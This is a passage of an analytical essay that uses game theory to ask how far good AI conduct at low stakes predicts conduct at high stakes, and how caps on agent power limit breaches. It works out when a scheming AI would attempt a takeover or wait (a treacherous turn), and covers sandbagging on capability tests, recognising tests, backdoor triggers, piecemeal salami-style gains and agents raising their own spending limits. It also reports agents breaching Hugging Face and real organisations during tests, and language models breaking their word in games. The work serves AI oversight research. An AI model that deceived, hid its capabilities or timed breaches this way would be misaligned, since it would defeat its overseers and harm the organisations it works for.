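The low price of each attempt may matter as much to restraint as the success rate. An attacker with a 5 percent chance per attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, which would cost about $3,400 at $168 each. But repeated attempts work only if the failures have no consequences, so that f stays close to c. A watchful security team might notice the first failure, block the attacker and perhaps identify it. AISI's test didn't measure how often that would happen, because nobody was defending the network.

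METR's *time horizon* covers a wider range of work, mostly in software. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every four months. By May 2026 these models were reaching the limit of the test, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

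METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models did worse at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Seizing and keeping power takes a great deal of judgement, for instance about whom to trust and when to act, and there is little chance to practise.

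The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could put a model's horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI systems handle much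 shorter tasks in those companies' own research than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest, and that the gap is growing.

### How far AI runs organizations

Forethought's first two risk factors apply only when AI systems do the work of an institution, and few do so yet. Andon Labs' shop and café are run by AI, but they are tiny. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that even at Anthropic, which might be expected to have gone much further than most large companies, human researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role there.

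Anthropic is therefore not an AI-run organization in the sense used here, even if AI has helped to double its pace of progress. People still make the decisions and can refuse to take part in a breach, but AI may reduce the number who need to be persuaded. In informal polls, employees who used the company's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. But even if AI only doubled what each person could do, five people could do the work of ten, and the chance that all of them would go along would rise from 11 to 33 percent in the earlier example.

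We know much less about whether anyone could keep what they had seized. AISI's test ended when the model obtained the target credentials. A real company would then disconnect machines, change passwords and restore backups, which might remove the intruder within days. A time horizon shows how long a task would take a person, which has little to do with how long the result lasts when others are trying to undo it.

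AISI could start a new test where the last one stopped and give a security team with its own AI a month to take back the network. Even a model that usually won might not have gained much. If it had a 98 percent chance of keeping control each month, it would have only a 78 percent chance of keeping control for a year. At δ = 0.95, even a breach that was certain to succeed was worthwhile only if that yearly chance was at least about 82 percent.

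## What good conduct at low stakes shows about high stakes

Capability tests measure what an AI system could do with an opportunity, but not whether it would take one. Its record is the obvious evidence of that, but good conduct at low stakes may not show what it would do at high stakes. If a supplier has honestly delivered a hundred shipments of steel, the customer will normally trust it with the next. But if the next order is worth more than the other hundred together, the customer needs to know whether the supplier is honest or has been waiting for an order this valuable.

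### An opportunist with a good record

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies someone who must decide whether to trust a partner who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy can make the same promises as a friend, so only actions can show who is reliable. This gives the enemy a reason to serve honestly for a while, passing up small gains to earn trust, and then breach when the stake is large enough. Sobel's theory explains how partnerships can last without binding contracts, and also when exploiting a good reputation is worth losing it.

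Suppose a dishonest bookkeeper earns a fee of 1 per period and looks after an account holding 50. If she steals it, nobody will hire her again. At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, her future fees are worth 19, so she takes the 50 at once. Now suppose that each period there is a 1 in 100 chance that the account will hold 1,000 instead. If she waits for the large account, her future from the next period on is worth about 176, so she leaves the 50 alone. She handles an average of 99 small accounts honestly because she is waiting for the large one, which she empties when it arrives.

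Under the restraint condition, an actor who commits a breach loses only future honest earnings. The bookkeeper would also lose the chance of a more profitable breach later. Her good conduct on small accounts is therefore no evidence that honest earnings alone would keep her honest.

Her clients may suspect all this and hire her anyway. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) adapts a model by Kreps and Wilson to a board that fills a post for five terms. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 per term to the board. An abler one is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is loyal. An opportunist gets 2 per term for following the board's policy in the post, 3 for following his own, and 1 for doing as he likes out of the post. For a single term the board would choose the dull candidate, because a one-in-three chance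 of 1 is worth less than 0.5.

With five terms to fill, the board first appoints the abler man. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg construct, he follows the board's policy for three terms whether or not he is loyal, so the board learns nothing and still puts the chance that he is loyal at one in three. In the fourth term, an opportunist betrays the board half the time. If the man behaves well, the board's estimate rises to one half, and it tosses a coin to decide whether to keep him for the last term, when an opportunist would certainly follow his own policy. The board earns about 4.2 on average, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate, and gains a good deal from an opportunist's pretence of loyalty.

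In that example all the terms matter equally. If the last one mattered ten times as much to everyone, the board could give it to the abler man only one time in 20 after four good terms. If the board did so more often, an opportunist would do best to behave perfectly in the fourth term as well. The board would again learn nothing from good conduct, and it would prefer the dull candidate.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a series of decisions with growing stakes. An adviser knows the facts, and a decision maker who may secretly be biased relies on his reports. If she shows her bias, he stops telling her the truth, so she has reason to act fairly while larger decisions lie ahead. One example has ten decisions, each four times as important as the one before, and a 90 percent chance that she is biased. A biased decision maker acts fairly in the first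 six, which together carry less than half a percent of the total stakes, so the adviser's estimate of the chance that she is unbiased stays at 10 percent. The estimate rises only when she begins to risk exposure, and it reaches 50 percent just before the last decision, which carries three quarters of the total stakes.

### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI and called the result a *treacherous turn*. His definition, quoted in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), begins, "While weak, an AI behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systems that seem to share people's aims during training but reveal other priorities once they are deployed and capable enough.

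Unlike Sobel's enemy, who waits for a larger stake, Bostrom's AI waits for a better chance of success. With the payoffs used earlier for permanent entrenchment, complying forever is worth 200, and an attempt is worth more than that once its chance of success exceeds 23 percent. A system with a 5 percent chance therefore complies. Suppose its chance has risen to 30 percent and will be 60 percent next year. An attempt now is worth 236, which is already more than complying forever. But waiting a year is worth about 382, so the system keeps behaving well, and its good conduct doesn't show that a breach is still worth less than complying.

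The system has less reason to wait if its developer may replace it first. If replacement would leave it with nothing, it does better by acting now if the chance of being replaced within the year is above 39 percent. Frequent replacement could therefore make some attempts come earlier, when they are more likely to fail, but it could also provoke attempts that would not otherwise happen.

An AI system can also hide its capabilities. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who is known to be an adversary. If the spy has a secret source of information, the spy leaves it unused for a while so that the target assumes the spy is ignorant and acts more openly. An AI system with a similar motive might deliberately do badly on a capability test, and its overseers would then underestimate both its chance of a successful breach and the stakes they were trusting it with.

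*Scheming AIs* notes that some definitions of the treacherous turn require a deliberate betrayal and others don't. If a system sincerely shared its developer's aims until it became powerful, and its aims then changed, it would have had nothing to hide beforehand, so even a perfect lie detector would have missed the danger.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a supplier is reliable. If opportunists always behave well in small dealings, a hundred clean dealings leave the estimate at 70 percent, and so would a million. The record is informative only if opportunists sometimes slip, perhaps because they are impatient or misjudge what they can get away with. If they slip in 1 percent of dealings, they get through 100 without a slip with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. By Bayes' rule, the customer's estimate after 100 clean dealings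 is then

0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.37) ≈ 0.86.

The estimate depends on how often opportunists slip and how long the record is:

| Opportunists slip in | After 100 clean dealings | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no dealings | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.01% of dealings | 70% | 72% | 86% |
| 0.1% of dealings | 72% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of dealings | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If an opportunist is ten times as careful, it takes ten times as many tests to get the same assurance. Developers have an advantage here, because they can run an AI system through thousands of dealings far more cheaply than a customer can test a steel supplier. But they have to vary the dealings, because a system that behaves well in one situation may just repeat that behavior when it meets the same situation again.

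The customer doesn't know how careful opportunists are. If half of them slip in 1 percent of dealings and the other half never slip, a clean record can rule out only the careless half. The customer's estimate of the chance that a supplier is reliable then never rises above about 82 percent, however long the record. Honest mistakes also weaken the evidence. If all opportunists slip in 1 percent of dealings and reliable suppliers slip in half a percent, 100 clean dealings raise the estimate from 70 to only 79 percent.

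Whether 86 percent is enough depends on how much the customer could lose. If the customer gains 10 by trusting a reliable supplier, trust breaks even on average when a betrayal would mean losing about 64. So 86 percent may be enough for a shipment of steel, but the customer could lose many times more from a breach that gave the supplier lasting power.

### Whether habits carry over

All of this assumes that an opportunist reconsiders before each dealing, and people often don't. Someone who has always told shops when they undercharge her probably does it without much thought, and might return a lost wallet full of cash just as automatically. If conduct comes from character or habit, how people act in small dealings is a fair guide to how they will act in large ones. Something similar could be true of AI systems, because training rewards good conduct across many tasks and adjusts the same network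 each time. What a system learns on small tasks may therefore also govern how it acts on large ones.

Someone who believes that good conduct becomes a habit would start the calculation above from an estimate higher than 70 percent. That belief needs evidence beyond a clean record, because a careful opportunist is just as likely to have one.

Vespa and Wilson's laboratory games give it only mixed support, since cheating carried over more readily than cooperation when chance changed the payoffs.

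For AI, a more direct test comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research agency IARPA's programme on hidden backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that the evaluation team tried to produce a treacherous turn by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The team used simple environments, with a signal or a second agent as the observer, and set the rewards to favour a turn, but none appeared. The team could easily plant one by tampering with the training data or having the agent imitate examples.

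This is some evidence against the idea that a system will find the strategy whenever it is advantageous. However, the agents were small and the environments simple. Such an agent has to make a turn by chance before rewards can reinforce it, whereas a language model trained on text about deception can generate the plan without having tried it. The lack of a turn also isn't necessarily evidence of good habits, because agents that always misbehaved wouldn't show one either.

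The agents with planted triggers show that a clean record may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave later. In one of the programme's environments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava. The team trained some agents to head into the lava if they saw five lava squares forming a cross. Since a random layout rarely contains a cross, such an agent can pass many ordinary runs. Inspectors would do better to look inside the model for a trigger, and the programme developed ways to do this. But Reese and colleagues say that for large language models the traditional detection methods are obsolete and would take too much computing.

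### Language models in repeated games

Experiments on language models show how much the models' conduct depends on the situation. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. In each round an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Announcements were not binding, and making them carried no penalty. Afterwards the agents saw everything that happened and rated how far they trusted one another. The experimenters ran 20 trials in each of 126 conditions.

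In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke its word 97 percent of the time in a game where diners split the bill and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. It did so 15 percent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 62 percent across the six games, and Llama's from 10 to 99 percent. A customer who had seen Claude keep its word 1,000 times out of 1,000 in one game would have badly misjudged how it behaved in another. This is a serious problem for the argument from habit, although the games differed in their rules as well as their stakes.

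Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt anyone. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive dish. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as idle talk. The models that believed the announcements could lose out in every round.

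Sobel's enemy starts out honest and cheats later, but several of the models did the opposite. Claude broke its word every time in the first round of the restaurant game, 6 percent of the time in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. When the agents could contribute to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke their word almost every time in the first round but 10 percent of the time or less by the ninth, perhaps because they had learned that lying didn't benefit them.

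Only one case got worse over time. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10 percent to more than 33 percent in a game where everyone loses unless somebody volunteers to make a sacrifice. There is little sign that GPT-5.2 had built up trust in order to exploit it, though the rise looks a little like that. Only 4.5 percent of those breaches followed a private plan to deceive, compared with over 90 percent in the conditions with the most broken announcements.

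The stakes in these games were the same in every round. The experimenters could test Sobel's theory by making the tenth round pay 100 times as much, and telling some groups at the start and others only when the round arrived. An opportunist should behave better in the early rounds if it knows about the larger payoff in advance, as the bookkeeper did, while an agent that acts from habit should behave the same in both groups.

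Other experiments describe much higher stakes. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about dangers such as military escalation and election manipulation. In one, a defence minister who doesn't know what the rival state will do must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster. The models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides 39 percent of the time. In scenarios built as a prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent.

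Each scenario happened only once, so the models had no reputation to protect. Claude's cooperation must have come from something else, perhaps a disposition produced by its training. This is the best support here for the argument from habit, but it seems to conflict with CoopEval, in which all six models cheated when the games were played once. This may be because CoopEval used abstract games, while a story about autonomous weapons leads a model to act as a responsible minister should. The stakes in both experiments were hypothetical.

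Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, added punishment. They had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a regulator, an AI developer and a user, in single rounds and in series of ten rounds. A developer that skips safety work saves 0.5 in payoff but loses 1.5 if the regulator is strict. If the user will adopt the product either way, the developer therefore does better on average by complying when the chance of a strict regulator is above one third.

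In the single rounds, GPT-4o's regulators became stricter when they earned more for catching an unsafe developer, but its developers wavered between safe and unsafe work. When users could see the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o's users became more trusting and its developers safer. With the same information, Mistral's users had little trust. Both models are old, but in the tournaments that varied the length of the game, models from different companies also changed their behavior in opposite directions. A developer can't assume a rule that restrains one model will restrain another.

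### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it, whatever it would do otherwise. Suppose opportunistic models recognise nine tests out of ten and misbehave in 1 percent of the rest. A hundred clean tests are then only as informative as ten unrecognised ones. They raise the estimated chance that a model is not opportunistic from 70 to 72 percent, compared with 86 percent if opportunistic models recognised none of the tests. If models get better at recognising tests, the same record will become weaker evidence.

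Cobben and colleagues checked whether models had recognised the test and changed their behaviour by having another model read the written reasoning of ten of the models they tested. It found signs of this in 0.34 percent of the samples on average, and in no more than 2 percent for any model. This is reassuring about models that write down what they notice. But Shi and colleagues warn that a private plan may not reflect the computation that produces an action, and the same doubt applies to the written reasoning in this check.

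Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would, since a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may see no harm in cheating. Evaluators can reduce both errors by making tests more realistic, but they can't offer a system a real chance at lasting power to see whether it takes it, and a capable system may well notice that a simulated chance is too good to be true.

### The breaches of 2026

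In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been in contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

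The agents at Hugging Face don't look much like Sobel's enemy or Bostrom's AI. They had no prospect of lasting power, and they revealed themselves for a very small prize. An opportunist waiting for a decisive moment would have left Hugging Face alone, as the bookkeeper left the 50.

The agents might still have been calculating, but with no concern for the future. If an agent cares only about the task in front of it, its discount factor is 0, so the right side of the restraint condition is also 0 and any gain justifies a breach. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes models that want a high reward for its own sake from models that seek it as a means to something else. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how a test works seems closer to the first kind. METR's finding about motive can't establish that the agents were calculating, because they could also have pursued the task without weighing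 any consequences, much as Luna dismissed a worker without remembering its own policy.

Either way, reputation would do little to restrain such agents, but their overseers would detect them early. A patient opportunist would be much harder to detect. The intrusion doesn't show whether patient opportunists exist, since they would have stayed out of it.

OpenAI, which had a reputation and a business to protect, bore the consequences of the breach. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company says it paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The Press Trust of India reported that after another agent got around its restrictions on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause further training and testing of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not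 reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

Withdrawing a model because it misbehaved in tests makes sense even if good conduct in tests proves little. Suppose reliable systems misbehave by honest mistake in 0.1 percent of dealings, and opportunists misbehave in 1 percent. If the estimated chance that a system is reliable starts at 70 percent, a single lapse lowers it to 19 percent, while 100 clean dealings raise it only to about 85 percent.

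If OpenAI trains a model on its slips until they stop, the model may have become more reliable, or it may only have learned which kinds of slip its overseers notice. A clean record after such training is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the same record from a model that never needed it. OpenAI could keep some kinds of test out of training and use them only to check the result.

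## Limits on how much one move can take

A customer that can't tell an honest supplier from a patient opportunist can still decide how much to entrust to the supplier. If the most the supplier could steal is worth less to it than the customer's future orders, either kind of supplier does better by delivering the steel. A *structural cap* limits how much any one breach can take or how long the gain can last, and the simplest kind limits the amount.

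### Where to set the limit

With the usual numbers (c = 10, p = 4 and δ = 0.95), a breach costs the supplier 114 in future earnings, so the limit has to keep the largest gain from one move below 114. This assumes that the customer detects every breach. Let D be the chance that it does, and suppose that a breach it misses never comes to light. The restraint condition becomes

g ≤ D·δ(c − p)/(1 − δ).

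If the customer detects half of all breaches, the ceiling falls to 57. If it detects one in ten, the ceiling is 11.4.

Lasting gains need a much lower ceiling. Suppose a breach adds b to the actor's payoff in this period and every later one, even while the others punish it. The gain is then worth b/(1 − δ), the factor 1/(1 − δ) cancels as it did for entrenchment, and the condition is

b ≤ D·δ(c − p).

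With certain detection, b can be at most 5.7 per period. Greater patience can't raise this limit above 6, the amount punishment takes away each period.

Whoever sets the limit also has to guess the actor's discount factor, δ. If δ is really 0.9, the future loss is 54, so with a limit of 100, breaches that gain between 54 and 100 are not deterred. Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face may give the future no weight, in which case no limit deters them. The limit is still useful then because it caps the damage.

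### Splitting an exchange and starting small

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid, and since both foresee this, neither wants to go first. They can solve the problem by each dividing their million into, say, a hundred gifts of $10,000 and taking turns. Neither then risks more than $10,000 at a time, and no court has to enforce the agreement, because anyone who is cheated stops giving.

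The steel customer can do the same. If it pays for the whole order in advance, and the supplier could gain 300 by not delivering, the supplier will keep the money. If it splits the order into three lots and pays for each only after the previous one has arrived, the supplier can gain only 100 at a time, which is less than 114. Schelling suggests that lenders may ask for repayment in instalments for a similar reason.

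Argument and familiar practice both support splitting an exchange into instalments, but the arrangement can fail at the last payment. The donor who pays last can safely keep the final $10,000, so the agreement unravels as it does for a supplier that knows the date of its last sale. Splitting an exchange therefore works best between people who expect to deal with each other again, or who don't know which instalment will be the last.

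Partners who don't yet trust each other can also begin with small stakes and raise them. Schelling advises negotiators who face a major issue to settle some minor ones first for practice. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson 1999) models a partnership in which neither side knows the other's motives. The partners choose the stakes together, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Only one equilibrium passes a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate the plan, and in it they start small. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 1999), describes other equilibria in which trustworthy and untrustworthy partners are told apart more quickly.

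How fast the stakes rise also matters. Suppose δ = 0.95 and an opportunist can steal the current stake once but, for simplicity, earns nothing from honest dealing. If the stake is 10 this year and 20 next year, waiting is worth 19, so the opportunist behaves well for now. If next year's stake is only 10.4, waiting is worth 9.9, so it steals the 10 at once. Growth of less than about 5 percent a year therefore exposes opportunists while they can do little harm, and faster growth gives them a reason to wait. Honest earnings would make waiting more attractive, so the safe pace is probably slower still. That may well be too slow for most businesses, which would then have to rely on keeping the final stake below the ceiling.

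Payment companies are starting small with AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, thinks consumers have to gain confidence in payment agents by using them. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live transaction in which an agent bought a cup of coffee. An agent that would cheat for a large enough gain would still buy the coffee honestly, so a growing record of such purchases is a poor reason to raise an agent's spending limit very far.

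### Limits on banks and commodity traders

Banking regulators have long limited how much a bank may have at stake with any one borrower or trading partner. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, sets the limit in *Large exposures* at 25 percent of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. The limit is 15 percent when one of the world's most important banks deals with another. A bank must report its 20 largest exposures to its national supervisor, which enforces the standard. It must also report any breach immediately and correct it quickly.

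A bank with capital of 100 can therefore lose at most 25 when one borrower fails, whether through fraud or bad luck. But a fraudulent borrower could take 25 from each of ten such banks and keep 250. The Basel limit protects each lender from ruin but doesn't cap the borrower's total gain. It also exempts lending to governments, the borrowers against which courts can do least.

The Basel Committee justifies the limit by pointing to past bank failures caused by lending too much to one borrower or connected group. Those failures are decent evidence for having a limit, but they don't show that 25 percent is the right one. The limit's effect is also hard to separate from that of the other rules and inspections the same banks face.

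Position limits in commodity markets come closer to capping the gain itself. A futures contract is a promise to deliver a commodity, such as wheat, at a later date. A trader who holds contracts for more wheat than anyone can deliver can demand almost any price from those who owe it. To prevent this, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader may hold. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* covers 25 physical commodities in the spot month, when delivery falls due. According to Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*, each of these limits is at or below 25 percent of the estimated supply available for delivery.

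According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Adopts Final Rule for Position Limits* (2020), the exchanges must set their own limits no higher than the federal ones, but they may grant some exemptions. Businesses that hold contracts to hedge a real risk, as a miller might, are also exempt.

If nobody corners the wheat market in a given year, that doesn't prove the limits work, because the exchanges' own monitoring may have prevented it, or nobody may have tried. The 2020 rule allows a better test because it introduced federal limits for some contracts and only changed them for others. If the limits prevent squeezes, sudden price jumps just before delivery should have declined more in the newly covered contracts than in the rest.

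### Spending limits for AI agents

Several companies now sell similar limits for AI agents. Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, lets the owner of an agent's wallet cap each transaction and the total per day, week and month. If the owner sets no limit, the wallet can move 100 USDC a month. Circle itself rejects any request above the limit, and it emails the owner a one-time code to confirm a change to the limit. An agent that can read the owner's email might therefore be able to raise its own limit.

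Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026) describes payment cards with similar caps, as well as limits on how many purchases an agent can make in a given time and from which kinds of merchant. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that Coinbase's wallets cap each transaction and an agent's total spending per session. According to The Paypers, Mastercard introduced a product in June 2026 that enforces a business's spending limits at the point of payment, and it has since completed a pilot in Singapore.

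All of these limits operate outside the AI model. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains why. A language model may mistake an ordinary response for permission to spend, or pay twice after an unexpected retry. Telling the model not to spend more than $100 would make the limit depend on the same judgment it is supposed to guard against.

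The evidence that these limits work comes mainly from the companies that sell them. Coinbase called its x402 payment standard "battle-tested" after 50 million transactions, and Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) cites a reported total of over 150 million. These figures count payments but don't show how many improper ones the limits stopped, which is the relevant number. Some banks aren't convinced. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that shop with its customers' cards, and that agents still make few card purchases. An independent team could learn more by giving a capable agent a wallet with these limits and rewarding it for overspending.

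The limits also leave gaps by design. Circle checks only requests that pass through it, so a recipient that already has permission to draw on the wallet can do so elsewhere without a check. An agent can also stay within a spending limit while doing something its owner never allowed. In an example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves renewing a contract with a named supplier, and the agent finds a cheaper seller. The purchase is under the limit, but nobody approved the seller.

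### How small breaches add up

Small breaches are usually harder to notice than large ones, which weakens any limit that applies to one move at a time. Suppose the supplier could gain 100 from a breach that the customer would certainly detect, but would then lose 114. It stays honest. If it can instead gain 20 by mixing a little cheap steel into a shipment, with a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is only 11.4, so the breach is profitable. It will be just as profitable next time, and on average the supplier gets through ten such shipments, gaining 200, before the customer catches it. Cheating this way is worth about 259 in total, compared with 200 from staying honest.

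Large companies may be leaving an opening for theft. PYMNTS reports that 61 percent of firms in one study reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but a careful thief could avoid the checks by making small payments that appear low-risk.

Small gains can also add up to control. Suppose the supplier has promised not to take over the second mill, but secretly buys its shares at a fair price in eleven lots of 5 percent. If each purchase has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the supplier reaches a majority undetected with probability 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. A single attempt at permanent entrenchment was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 0.23. Buying one lot a year delays control, but the plan is still worth about 207, slightly more than the 200 from keeping the promise. After five undetected purchases,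 it is worth about 308. A modest increase in the chance of detection would have deterred the supplier from starting, but may not deter it from continuing once it is halfway through.

Detection isn't always enough, either. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes a child who is told not to go in the water and sits on the bank with his feet in it. He then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. They see every step, but no step seems worth a confrontation. Politicians call this *salami tactics*. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger pieces of their own party.

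Maass finds that such tactics appeal to states when, among other things, retaliation would be costly and reversal is unlikely. The main cases, according to Inkstick's *Beneath the State Part II*, are Florida between 1809 and 1819, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Cases in which a state gained ground can show how the tactics work, but not how often they fail. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had tried them in Cuba and gone too far.

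The parents in Schelling's example could have called the child back sooner, but a victim may have no better choice than to give way each time. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that share a territory. In each period the first state takes some land, and the second either accepts this or starts a war that only one of them will survive. The more land a state held in the previous period, the better its chance of winning. In equilibrium the first state always takes as much as it can without causing a war. Whether it ever stops taking land depends on how much land affects the odds of winning.

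Suppose that δ = 0.95, that the victim's losses from war would equal two periods' use of the whole territory, and that the expanding state starts with 60 percent. If a state with a share x of the territory wins a war with probability x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), the expanding state first takes just over half a percent of the territory and has all of it by the 28th period. If land matters less to who wins, and the probability is √x/(√x + √(1 − x)), the expanding state stops at about 71 percent. In both cases, war is the victim's only possible response, and fighting would not leave it better off.

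### Counting the total and punishing each step

The most direct remedy is to limit the total as well as each move. The Basel standard treats connected borrowers as one, so a bank has to add up its exposures to two companies if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. The CFTC counts futures, options and equivalent swaps together, so a trader can't escape the limit by buying the same exposure in another form.

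AI agents make it harder to limit how much one move can take, because one owner can run many copies. If a hundred copies each had a wallet with Circle's default limit, together they could move 10,000 USDC a month. A limit per wallet does little unless someone adds up what all the wallets move. Common ownership would be the obvious test for which wallets to count together, but agents that act together, as those at Hugging Face did, could also count as one.

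It also matters whether the total resets. A monthly spending cap starts from zero each month, so an agent that steals 100 a month takes 1,200 in a year without exceeding it. The cap slows the thief, which helps if someone is likely to notice in the meantime. Position limits and bank exposure limits don't reset, because they apply to what a trader holds or a borrower owes at any moment. A limit on holdings is therefore much safer than a monthly limit on purchases when gains can build up to control, as shares in a mill can.

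Schelling advises dividing the punishment as well. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds won't be believed, because ending the aid would hurt both sides. It can credibly threaten to cut the aid a little for each misuse. Likewise, someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should threaten a modest penalty for each step he takes towards it. Small penalties deter only if breaches are detected often. If the steel customer deducts 25 whenever it finds bad steel, it must catch more than 80 percent of bad shipments to deter a supplier who gains 20 from each one.

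Another remedy is a fixed threshold that triggers a serious response. Schelling says the threshold should depend on something visible, even if it is unimportant in itself. For example, a rule might punish people for carrying weapons, because carrying is easier to observe than intent to use them. But people can also learn from a threshold how far they can safely go, and Schelling warns against defining a transgression only by some critical amount. A rule for the mill could combine a small penalty for every undisclosed share with a forced sale of the whole holding if it exceeds 10 percent.

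Where no clear threshold is possible, Schelling suggests occasionally reacting strongly to something minor, like setting a few booby traps at random. The customer can do this by testing some shipments thoroughly. To deter the supplier from cheating for a gain of 20, the customer has to raise the chance of detection from 10 percent to about 17.5 percent. If a thorough test always finds bad steel, testing one shipment in eleven is enough. This costs little and stops a practice that would otherwise bring the supplier 200, provided the supplier can't tell which shipments the customer will test.

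### Gains that can't be divided

Some gains come all at once. A thief who copies a secret formula has all of it after a single act, and a buyer who already holds 49 percent of a company's shares gains control with the next 2 percent. Schelling's method works only if both the act and the punishment can be split into steps. In Fearon's model, too, gradual concessions keep the peace only if a small amount of land changes the odds of winning a war by a small amount. If land across a river would bring a sudden military advantage, the states may go to war over it.

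A spending limit is especially weak here, because the cost of a breach may have little to do with its value. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's hardened test network cost $168, which is more than Circle's default monthly limit but much less than most companies would let an employee spend without asking. An agent that already has access to a secret can send it to someone for almost nothing.

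Keeping stakes small also means giving up large projects, or paying more for them. JD Supra's *Basel III Framework Large Exposures* notes that a large loan might require capital of only 5 to 10 percent of its value under the ordinary rules. The older limit on exposures required a bank to have capital of at least four times its largest single exposure. A bank that wanted to lend 100 to one borrower would need capital of 400, and a bank with less would have to turn the borrower away or share the loan with other banks.

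The steel customer can also raise the ceiling by paying more for honest service. Each extra 1 per period that the supplier earns by staying honest adds 19 to its future loss if it cheats. If the customer is building a bridge and has to trust the supplier with an order worth 300 to steal, it can keep the supplier honest by raising the supplier's earnings from 10 to about 20 per period. The bridge may be worth the extra payment. But the same payment does far less against a lasting gain, because each extra 1 per period offsets a gain of only 0.95 per period.

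## Dividing authority and keeping a breach reversible

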